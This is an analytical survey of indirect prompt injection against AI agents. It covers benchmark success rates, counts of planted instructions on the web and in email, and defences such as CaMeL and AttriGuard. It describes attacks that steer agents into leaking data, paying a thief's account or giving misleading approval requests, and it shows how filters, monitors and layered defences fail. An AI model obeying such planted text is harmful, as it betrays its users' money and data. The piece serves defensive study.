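These rates are low, but they apply to one set of attacks at one time. In the summer, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September card lists 4.8 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, which is the most likely reason the rate more than doubled.

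The other tests on the card used attackers that had been prepared beforehand. In the programming and screen tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. For web browsing, Anthropic reused attacks that had worked on an older Claude model. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection. Those safeguards lowered most of the rates.

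| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

The attempts in the first row also aren't independent. If each attempt had a 9.26 per cent chance of success, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, but they never succeeded in nine of them.

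The programming figures also mostly measure Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a filter decides that a request looks like hacking. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95 per cent of the valid answers. With the stronger attacker it gave about 64 per cent, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed no injections. That doesn't prove it would have resisted the rest, since the filter may have passed on the attacks most likely to work. Users get both models and the filter together, so the rates in the table are the ones that matter to them.

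Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker far more favourable to the attack than real conditions, because a criminal can't usually practise 200 times on the victim's own set-up. That is probably true of a company's private system, but the argument is weaker for a widely sold assistant, since anyone can buy an account and practise on it, as Radware did with ChatGPT.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports how well Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood automated attackers. It gives a score after 150 attempts that appears to be the share of attacks the model resisted. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 87 and 100 per cent, depending on which model did the attacking, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 3 and 17 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most effective attacker in the study, and its lowest score came against itself.

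### The program around the model and the person who is harmed

Strong results for a few models don't carry over to agents in general. *INFUSE* (October 2026) covers 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, with instructions planted in places such as file names, settings and archives. On average, 19.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs, so most failed attacks left the user with little sign that anyone had tried.

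The software that connects the model to its tools also affects how often hijacking succeeds. *MemHarmBench* (November 2026) compares OpenClaw with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each running on two somewhat older models. With GPT-5, OpenClaw adopted the planted goal in 75.0 per cent of cases and Claude Code in 62.5 per cent; with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 76.4 and 59.4 per cent. Changing the model moved the rate by about three points at most, while changing the agent moved it by 12 to 17. Neither model is among the most resistant, so these results don't show that the choice of model is unimportant. But a low rate on a model's system card doesn't guarantee a low rate in every product built on that model.

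A single success rate also doesn't show whom the attacks harm. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) introduces StakeBench, a test for agents that act on websites, and sorts attacks by whether they harm the user, a seller or the platform. In 3,168 attacked runs with four combinations of agent and model, attacks on sellers succeeded most often and disrupted the agent's work most. When attacks targeted users, the agent often still completed the requested task without disruption. Nearly every successful attack also did some harm to the platform, whatever its main target.

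In 56 per cent of *MemHarmBench* cases, averaged over the four combinations, the agent took up the attacker's goal, formally completed the user's task and did nothing else that looked abnormal.

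## How common real attacks are

Controlled tests measure how often attacks succeed once the attacker's text has reached an assistant. To find out how often anyone sends such text, researchers and security firms have counted instructions planted on public web pages, messages caught by email filters, reported incidents, and confirmed losses.

Suppose a stranger sends Ines an email that tells her assistant to forward her payslip. A survey of the web will miss the email because it's in her inbox. Her provider counts the email only if its filter stops it, in which case Ines has lost nothing. If the email gets through, it can hurt her but isn't counted. If the assistant then forwards the payslip, the theft becomes a reported incident only if someone notices it and traces it to the assistant, and a confirmed loss only if someone can also establish what the stranger took.

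### Instructions on public web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves between 2 and 3 billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages with typical injection phrases. Google's model Gemini then classified each passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches came from papers, blogs and articles about prompt injection, so their number is a poor measure of how common attacks are.

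Most of the real instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, requests to keep AI systems away, or advice on how to summarise the page. One prank told assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Google found only a few attempts at data theft. Some told the AI to collect login details and email them to the attacker, but the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

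Google repeated the search on several monthly archives and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. But Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each archive. All else being equal, an archive of 3 billion pages should contain 50 per cent more cases than one of 2 billion. Criminals may well be getting more interested, but the same increase could come from a few websites copying the same text onto more pages.

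In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million websites, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. The phrases appeared 27,860 times. After checking the context, the researchers judged 12,075 of these to be genuine instructions to an AI system. They were on 9,676 pages of 285 websites, or about eight pages in every million. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's description of the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, although the search could find only phrases that the researchers already knew.

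Further cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers searched them only for pages that contained the phrases, so the extra cases help to describe the instructions but not to estimate how common they are.

Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were meant to extract data, nine of them targeting the AI's standing instructions and four targeting other secrets. The researchers' classification has no category for payments. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the AI's work, for example by making it return random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Some instructions belong to more than one group.

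In the Common Crawl data, website operators supplied 81 per cent of the instructions on their own sites, which also puts them in a different position from a stranger who emails an inbox. Text from visitors, such as comments, is the closest public equivalent of a stranger's email, and it accounted for 220 cases.

A web survey counts text that has accumulated, whereas an email filter counts messages as they arrive. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages, and 66 per cent of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, so the 9,676 pages can't all be counted as new attacks in October 2025. An assistant also might not read all of the injected text. About half of the 15,387 instructions were in headers, technical data that a server sends with a page and that is lost when a program extracts the page's text.

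#### Whether the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response:

100 × 4 × 13 = 5,200 trials.

The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, when small models read plain text. Extracting the text removes the formatting that hides the instruction from human readers, so it looks like any other sentence on the page. The rate for all models was 0.2 per cent when they read the complete response, but about a quarter of the trials with the complete response produced no usable answer because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

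These rates are far below the 57 per cent that CAISI measured for its tailored attacks. The models and tasks differ, but the poorer quality of the text probably explains much of the gap. Most of the website authors used a stock phrase, and 54 templates produced 95 per cent of the instructions. The low rates are reassuring about the text now on the web, but much less so about what a competent attacker could send. The trials also tested only summaries, so they don't show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the instructions.

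#### Requests for payments and company data

*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gives twelve examples from the firm's monitoring of the web. Four sought payments: a paid subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a transfer of 5,000 dollars. Another asked for a company's contact details.

Unit 42's examples show that people have put injected instructions online, but its report describes no agent that paid or leaked anything. Even so, Unit 42 writes that attackers now use injection for real attacks and that the danger is no longer theoretical. It rates each case by the instructions in the text, because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. This can make a case look worse than it is. The request for contact details got the highest rating, "critical", although it was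 plainly visible beside the copyright notice on what looks like a personal website. Its author may have been trying to annoy companies that copy the site with AI.

The 5,000-dollar transfer and the donation closely resemble two of the examples Forcepoint published in April. They may come from the same websites, so adding the two firms' findings together could count them twice.

### What an email filter counts

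Email providers can search mail that web surveys can't reach. In September 2026, Microsoft described a search of its customers' email for certain invisible characters, which attackers can use to write instructions that language models can read but people can't see. The first version of the search often matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these, most of the remaining matches were also harmless. They came from security software, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding examples.

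The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026, more than 1.3 million the next day, and 2.37 million on 26 February, the busiest day. Counting every match as a hidden instruction would suggest that attacks on AI assistants grew about sixtyfold between 8 and 9 February.

When Microsoft examined a sample of the messages, it found no instructions to an AI. They were ordinary phishing emails that offered loans and credit to businesses, and the senders had added invisible characters to get them past filters. Roughly 96 per cent of the matches came from one campaign's finance-themed senders. Microsoft's own filter still caught more than 99 per cent of the messages by other means, such as the sender's reputation.

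An analyst would again have misread the totals in May. The campaign had started before the criminals adopted the invisible characters, and it continued after they largely stopped using them in the middle of that month. On a chart, the drop would have looked like the end of a wave of AI attacks.

A sample can't rule out a few real injections among so many messages. Hidden characters do sometimes carry instructions, as they did, according to Trent, in the invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed in October. Searching for these characters is worthwhile, but someone has to read the hidden text before counting a message as an attack on an assistant.

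Even a message with a real instruction may not be an attempt to hijack someone's assistant. Nearly all such messages that Sublime had seen by June targeted AI security tools. A filter could also have counted the 6,000 emails that people sent to Irarrázaval's assistant as 6,000 attacks, although he had invited them as part of a contest. Google's fraud detection suspended the account because of the volume of messages and the assistant's rapid requests, and Irarrázaval needed three days to get it back.

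Other instructions come from businesses that want publicity. Microsoft has found links on websites, and in some emails, that open a person's AI assistant with a request already entered, much as in the Reprompt attack. The request makes the assistant remember the website as a trusted source for future recommendations. These are real injections against ordinary people's assistants, but they resemble the search promotion in Google's survey more than they resemble theft.

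Better figures may become available. Microsoft told customers that its email filter would start to label injection attempts separately, with a trial version from July 2026 and general release in September. Totals for that label would be more useful than a count of odd characters, but they would omit injections that the filter missed and cover only customers with certain licences. For now, firms mostly publish individual examples, like the Barracuda emails that Mascellino reported.

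### Incidents and losses

Incident reports come closer to measuring harm, but they can overstate or understate it. The OECD's entry on the fake software documentation presented a laboratory result as a real loss. Conversely, if an employee pays a thief because of an assistant's false summary, the company might report an ordinary invoice fraud because its records show only a forged email and an approved payment. The assistant's role will not appear in any statistics unless someone checks what it wrote.

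Confirmed losses are the strongest evidence of real attacks, but the theft from Grok's wallet seems to be the only one among the published cases of hijacked email and payment agents. It was unusually easy to confirm because the instruction and the transfer were both public and a community of token holders had a reason to investigate. A leak from a private mailbox is harder to confirm because it leaves no public record and no similar group is looking for it.

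### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

The known harm may be small because attacks are rare. The web surveys offer some support for this, since they found crude text and very few attempts to steal anything. Criminals also have easier ways to make money. The senders of the loan emails knew how to put invisible characters into millions of messages, but in the sample Microsoft examined, they used them only to deceive filters and people. Google argues that injection used to be rarely worth the effort because it was difficult and even a hijacked AI system often failed to carry out the attacker's task. It expects this to change as assistants become more capable and criminals automate their work.

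The absence of reported thefts by hijacked payment agents is fairly good evidence that such thefts are rare. People notice when money is missing, and a bank can trace where it went. If agents often paid strangers without their owners' consent, some owners would have complained publicly by now. This reasoning doesn't cover payments that people made themselves because an assistant gave them a false summary.

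Data theft is hard to notice because the owner still has the data. The ShadowLeak and EchoLeak attacks left the user little or nothing to notice. In Gray Swan's first contest, thousands of attacks succeeded even though most scenarios required the agent to hide the hijacking. These were all tests, but they show that an attacker can take data without giving the victim any obvious reason to report a theft.

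Nobody outside the companies that run mailboxes and assistants can check how often data is stolen from mailboxes this way, because an investigator would need the private emails and a record of what the assistant did after reading them. Anyone can repeat Google's search, because the archive is public, but web surveys are a poor guide to thefts from mailboxes. A thief who wants one company's mail has no reason to publish the instruction on a website when he can email it to an employee. Khodayari and colleagues add that a malicious website could show its instruction only to selected AI agents and serve Common Crawl a harmless page.

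Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, including some that use calendar invitations. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as 150 dollars a month. The advertisements suggest that some criminals see a market for these tools, but they don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them.

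The formula for repeated attempts also shows how many leaks could have gone unnoticed. If each of *N* leaks has the same independent chance *d* of becoming publicly known, the chance that none has become known is

(1 − *d*)ᴺ.

If one leak in ten becomes known, 30 leaks would very probably have produced at least one public case, because the chance of all 30 staying hidden is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The same confidence would require about 300 leaks if one in a hundred becomes known, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand does. Nobody has measured what share of leaks becomes known, so the lack of public cases is compatible with anything from no leaks to hundreds.

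The calculation overestimates the chance that a criminal who sends the same email to many people will go undetected, because those leaks are not independent. Once one victim finds the email, the provider can search every other mailbox for it. A large campaign that stole data through a popular assistant would probably have been discovered, especially if it had run for months like the loan emails. A thief who wrote a different email for each of a few chosen victims would be much less likely to be caught.

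Mass theft through email assistants and unauthorised payments by agents are therefore probably rare so far. There is too little published evidence to tell whether targeted theft from individual mailboxes is also rare. The companies that run the assistants could provide better evidence by searching their stored mail and activity records for each attack that researchers disclose, then publishing what they searched and how far back the records went.

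## Defences and how much damage they prevent

Developers have four ways to try to protect users from injected instructions. They can filter out the injected text before the model reads it, train the model to ignore it, design the agent so that the text can't determine which actions it takes, or limit what a hijacked agent can do. Filters and training work only if a model judges each text correctly. The other two are meant to work even when the model judges wrongly, but they also stop the agent from doing some of the tasks people want it to do.

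### Filters for injected text

A typical filter is a small model that classifies incoming text as safe or suspicious. He et al. compared several filters on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Averaged over four standard attacks, hijacking succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time with no defence and 0.9 per cent with a classifier called PIGuard. But PIGuard reduced utility from 57.6 to 34.8 per cent even without an attack, presumably because it also blocked text the agent needed. With a filter that uses an ordinary language model to delete only the injected instructions, 0.5 per cent of attacks succeeded and utility was 54.4 per cent.

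Testers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to each one. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99 per cent of injections is useless because an attacker's job is to find the other 1 per cent. This is right when an attacker can keep trying, but a filter that stops most copies of a mass mailing still protects most of the recipients.

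A filter that looks for instructions can miss attacks that use only false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 on 935 injected instructions and 108 false-data attacks. It caught 326 of the instructions and none of the false-data attacks.

### Training the model to resist

Training a model to resist injected instructions sometimes makes it less useful. He et al. tested two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on a small Llama model. Both reduced the success rates of two attacks from 10.9 and 17.1 per cent to zero, but utility fell from 35.3 per cent to 17.7 with StruQ and 23.5 with SecAlign. A later method, MetaSecAlign, cut the success rates of the same attacks on a larger Llama model from about 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Utility rose from 59.8 to 78.3 per cent because the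 training happened to fix small formatting errors that the original model often made in its tool calls.

MetaSecAlign gave weaker protection against a persistent attacker. An automated attacker that had up to 200 attempts per case, with feedback after each one, succeeded in 24.6 per cent of cases.

Makers of commercial models now include such training as standard. In Choi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 with no added defence obeyed only 0.2 per cent of the 935 injected instructions, so a filter could have prevented almost no further harm.

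### Agents that plan before they read

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that an attacker can hijack the model and ask how to build a safe agent anyway. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

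- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot could fetch a link to the customer's last order this way.
- **Plan-then-execute.** The agent settles on its tool calls before it reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each file and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice but can't make the agent open other files.
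- **Dual LLM.** One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
- **Code-then-execute.** The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer, which helps when the user is the attacker.

The answers must be tightly restricted. One of the paper's case studies would let a model pass on names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether a creative attacker could fit something harmful even into those.

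All of these designs limit what the user can ask for. An agent can plan "send today's schedule to my boss" in advance, but not "deal with my inbox", because the right actions depend on the contents of the emails.

### CaMeL and the request to pay an invoice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of the code-then-execute type. It builds on the dual LLM design, which Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose Ines tells a CaMeL agent to "pay the invoice in this email". A *privileged* model sees her request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps:

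1. Fetch the email.
2. Ask the *quarantined* model for the account number and the amount.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

Ordinary software runs the program. The quarantined model reads the invoice but has no tools. The software stores that model's answers in variables and never passes their contents to the privileged model.

If the invoice contains an instruction to send Ines's payslip to a stranger, the payslip isn't sent, because no step in the program opens it or sends an email. Even if the quarantined model is completely hijacked, it can only return a wrong account number or amount. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's branches runs, if it has any, but can't add a new one.

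A thief can steal the rent by changing the account number in step 3, without adding a step to the program. He could inject an instruction that makes the quarantined model return his account number, or he could print that number on a forged invoice, which the model would read correctly. In both cases, the program runs its planned steps and sends the rent to the thief.

CaMeL has a second mechanism for this problem. The software labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and the labels carry over to anything derived from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a set of rules. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of such a rule for payments, written in a logic for statements about time:

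**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point in every possible run", and "tainted" means the value came from an untrusted source. So the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from text a stranger could have written.

The rule blocks payments to both the thief and the landlord, because both account numbers arrived by email and the label shows only where a number came from, not whether it is right. To pay the landlord, Ines has to approve the payment herself or get the account number from somewhere the thief can't write to, such as her list of saved payees.

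With no attack present, Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks on CaMeL and on their extension of it, which checks the whole program before any tool runs. Both systems blocked the same six tasks, and CaMeL completed only six of the other ten. The planning model was the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably have failed fewer of the tasks that the rules allowed. But a better plan can't help when the user's request requires paying an account whose number comes from a bill.

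CaMeL is also slow. In tests by He and colleagues, it averaged 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent.

#### Several CaMeL agents together

A system can lose CaMeL's protection if one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to email a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL with GPT-5.2, with no rules on how data could be used. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the programs written by the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the email agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and so wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

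The researchers' solution is to send the trusted request and the untrusted data separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The gap between 0.2 per cent and zero is small, but not all of those attacks were designed for this weakness, and one that was designed for it succeeded. Banks may also have to consider this weakness, since some assistants, including bunq's Finn, already pass results from one model to another.

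### False data in place of instructions

An attacker can also make an agent mistake untrusted data for trusted data, which Choi and colleagues call *agent data injection*. The mail system supplies an email's sender address, so the agent has some reason to trust it, but the sender writes the body. In their attack, the body contains text that the model mistakes for a separate email from someone the user knows.

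They write the trusted data as *D*ᴛ, the untrusted data as *D*ᴜ, the user's instruction as *I* and the attacker's text as *A*. In both kinds of attack, the attacker can only add *A* to *D*ᴜ. With an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if it had received

(*I* + *A*, *D*ᴛ, *D*ᴜ),

and with a data injection, as if it had received

(*I*, *D*ᴛ + *A*, *D*ᴜ).

In the second case, the user's instruction stays the same, so the agent continues the task but gets the facts wrong. Training a model to separate instructions from data doesn't help, because the attacker's text is data.

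GPT-5.2 had followed 0.2 per cent of the injected instructions, but 49.1 per cent of the 108 false-data attacks succeeded against it. The table shows how added defences changed that success rate.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on trusted fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by rule | 22.2% | 81.4% |
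| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL without its rules on data let 25.0 per cent of the attacks through, because the quarantined model treated the false data as true and returned wrong values. The normal version, which has the rules, still let 23.1 per cent through because a programming error removed the "untrusted" label from some values. Only the strict version stopped every attack, but it also blocked more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

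The attacks assume that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. This is realistic for a product anyone can buy or download, but less realistic for a bank's internal system. The thief with the forged invoice doesn't need this knowledge, because his account number is ordinary untrusted data in the place where an account number belongs, and Ines has asked the agent to use it.

### AttriGuard

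He et al. designed AttriGuard to preserve more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL does. AttriGuard lets the model read everything, then tests whether the user's request or the outside text caused each proposed action.

When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the same model again on the same history, but with the outside text rewritten to be less commanding. Another model rewrites the text by turning code-like structures into plain sentences and direct address into third-person description, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains a request for a report. At the strongest setting, it also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary. If the second run doesn't propose the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it proposes the same tool with different values, a judge model checks whether the original call still fits the user's task.

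The idea behind this is a quantity that He and colleagues call the *control effect* of the outside text on a tool call *c*:

*CE*(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*).

Here *p* is the probability that the model proposes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀ is the probability after it reads a version that keeps the facts but can't steer it. Suppose an email raises the probability of a transfer from 3 to 60 per cent. The control effect is then log 20, or about 3.0. If Ines asked for the transfer herself, *p*₀ might be 85 per cent and *p* 90 per cent, which gives about 0.06. These probabilities usually aren't available from commercial models, so AttriGuard checks only whether the model proposes the call again after reading the second version.

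The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash compare well with those of other defences. The figures for tailored attacks come from 61 cases. In each case, an automated attacker that knew the defence had 200 attempts.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Standard attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | not reported | 11 |
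| PIGuard classifier | 34.8% | 0.9% | 52.5% | 7 |
| Language model that deletes injections | 54.4% | 0.5% | 29.5% | 21 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | not tested | 165 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 32 |

With a Llama model, AttriGuard reduced utility by about five percentage points, and 9.8 per cent of the tailored attacks succeeded. These are the best figures in the comparison for a defence that lets the agent read before it plans, but He and colleagues don't claim that AttriGuard is provably secure. They also tested their own system, and 6.6 per cent of 61 cases is only four successes.

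AttriGuard would probably allow Ines's payment to the thief. The rewriting is supposed to preserve facts, so the false account number would still be there in the second run, and the agent would propose the same payment. The case also resembles the editable to-do list that He and colleagues exclude, because Ines has let the invoice determine whom to pay.

### Limits on an email assistant

An email assistant without a tool for sending can't forward a payslip or send a resignation letter. The software firm Considus sells a program that connects AI assistants to Proton mailboxes. One setting lets the assistant file, label and draft messages but gives it no tool for sending them. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) argues that removing a tool is better than having the assistant refuse to use it, because an attacker can try to talk the assistant out of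 refusing. The reasoning is sound, and losing the tool is a minor inconvenience for someone who already reads drafts before sending them. It is a much bigger problem for a company that wants an agent to answer customers overnight.

Restricting the recipients keeps the assistant more useful. Considus's program refuses to write to an address that has appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment, but it allows addresses from the header, such as the sender's. This stops an email from making the assistant forward invoices to an address given in its text. But a stranger who emails Ines has his own address in the header, so the rule as described would let the assistant send him her payslip in a reply. Varonis's "Dan" got passwords from an OpenClaw agent this way. Allowing only contacts that Ines has approved would prevent this, but she would have to answer new correspondents herself,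 and the assistant could still forward a fraudulent invoice to a colleague on the list.

Blocking images from outside sites in the assistant's answers is the least disruptive defence, since email summaries rarely need them. It would have stopped EchoLeak after Microsoft's other safeguards had failed, but it closes only one route by which data can leave.

None of these limits protects Ines from a false summary that leads her to pay the thief herself.

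### Limits on a banking agent

A list of approved payees is the strongest limit on a banking agent, because it stops both the injected account number and the forged invoice. If Ines's agent can pay only accounts that she has saved, a thief has to get his own account onto the list, so the protection depends on who can add payees. The list gives almost no protection if the agent can add a payee from an invoice. The assistant that Positive Security tested could do this. The main drawback is that Ines has to enter each new payee by hand and check the number with the payee. An attacker could still make the agent pay her landlord twice, but Ines would have a good chance of getting that money back.

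A spending limit reduces how much a successful attack can steal. If a banking agent can spend at most 100 euros a day and its user, Ines, checks her account once a week, a thief can take up to 700 euros before she notices. The limit has to apply to the daily total, not just to each payment, because an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. It also has to allow her rent payment, so Ines would probably set a higher limit for her landlord than for accounts she has never paid. Even a strict limit does little to stop small thefts, such as a three-dollar charge for a fake licence.

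Delaying a payment gives someone time to object. The bank could hold the first payment to any new account for a day and notify Ines on her phone, so that she could ring her landlord before the money left. This works badly for urgent bills, and it helps only if someone reads the notification. Grok's wallet had no administrator, so a delay alone would probably not have saved its tokens.

Software outside the model has to enforce all of these limits. If they exist only as instructions in the agent's context, an attacker who hijacks the model may get it to ignore them too.

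### When a person's approval fails

Asking the user before each important action seems to be the simplest defence, and it lets a person catch what a model misses. However, people tire of being asked, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Willison points out that this happens to careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

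When an agent asks for approval, even an attentive user can't judge the action properly if the agent describes it falsely. Choi and colleagues tested three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which by default ask for the user's approval before running a command. A stranger's comment led each agent to conclude wrongly that the project's maintainer had recommended a fix. Each agent repeated this claim in the reasoning it displayed when asking for approval. The researchers think a user would probably approve, because the agent has accepted the attacker's version of events and explains it coherently. A user could discover the error by checking the original page, but then the agent would save them little work.

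The same thing could happen with Ines's rent. The agent asks, "Pay the landlord 900 euros, as she requested yesterday?" The amount and the date are right, and Ines is expecting the bill. Only the account number is wrong, and the question doesn't include it.

A better request would come from ordinary software and show the actual account number and amount, along with a note that the number came from an email and that Ines has never paid it before. CaMeL's labels could provide this information because they record the source of each value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data this way could make human checks more effective. Ines would still have to compare the number with one she got from her landlord some other way, but she would know to do so.

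Having another model decide when to involve a person can make matters worse. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a monitoring model referred 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a human and allowed the rest. It identified the false data as the problem in only one of the 14 and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13. A reviewer who checked those reasons might well have found nothing wrong and approved the action.

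The approval also has to come from the person. Considus admits that its program lets the assistant enter the confirmation itself, though the assistant is supposed to ask the user first. A hijacked assistant could enter it without asking, so Considus calls the step a speed bump and relies on its rule about recipients. An approval in the bank's app on Ines's phone is much safer, as long as the agent can't operate the phone.

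### More defences are not always safer

Since each defence has gaps, many developers combine several. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*. They ran an undefended agent and 65 different sets of one to four defences, drawn from a pool of 13, on AgentDojo. Further tests, including a few of the sets on a second benchmark, brought the total to 26,222 runs.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the agent completed 80 per cent of the user's tasks, and 13.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. The best low-overhead combination of defences marked where outside text began and ended, and gave the agent only the tools that the task seemed to need. It cut the attack success rate to 0.4 per cent, and the agent still completed 77.5 per cent of tasks. It also reduced the text the model had to process by 40 per cent.

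A set of four defences stopped every standard attack, but mostly because the agent did almost nothing, completing only 2 of 40 tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to the defences interfering with one another. In a related test, one defence added a marker to all outside text, including a file's ID, and the agent then could not find the file. Fixing how the four defences passed information to each other raised task completion from 5 to 35 per cent, and they still stopped every standard attack.

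The four defences gave no more protection than the pair against attacks tailored to them, which succeeded in 8 of 100 runs in both cases. A comparison based only on standard attacks would have favoured the set of four, even though it was far less useful.

Chen and colleagues then turned their repairs into a set of rules and gave them to OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which used them to fix six new pairs of defences. Agents using these pairs completed an average of 66.7 per cent of the user's tasks before the repairs and all of them afterwards. When Codex worked without the rules, the figure was 85.4 per cent. No standard attack succeeded in the runs that produced a result. Each pair was tested on only eight different tasks, so the perfect score is limited evidence, but it suggests that much of the lost utility comes from combining defences carelessly and not from security itself.

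Defences that work by removing unneeded tools, including the two low-overhead ones, can't stop an injected instruction from changing the account number in a payment the user asked for.

### Whether injection can be solved

OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution to prompt injection, which it compares to "scams and social engineering on the web" (Fortune, 2025). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, however, the company believes that finding attacks and responding to them quickly can "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time".

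The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion, based on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data that David C described in the Centre's 2025 post. The Centre also recommends layered defences, as Chen and colleagues note. It differs from OpenAI mainly in emphasis. OpenAI stresses how far a maker can reduce the risk by improving the model, while the Centre's argument gives developers a reason to build systems that keep the damage tolerable when the model fails.

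CaMeL's designers think it offers strong guarantees against some attacks, but they say in their paper that prompt injection is still unsolved. Someone still has to write and maintain its rules, and users still have to approve exceptions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, but they think an agent with a narrower job can.

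Trained resistance is arguably already good enough for many uses. GPT-5.2 obeyed 0.2 per cent of injected instructions, newer models have done better still in some tests, and thousands of emails failed to get one OpenClaw agent to reveal its secret. People accept imperfect spam filters and employees. Most users would be worse off with an assistant that loses half its usefulness to prevent a very rare attack, and they may switch to one without the protection.

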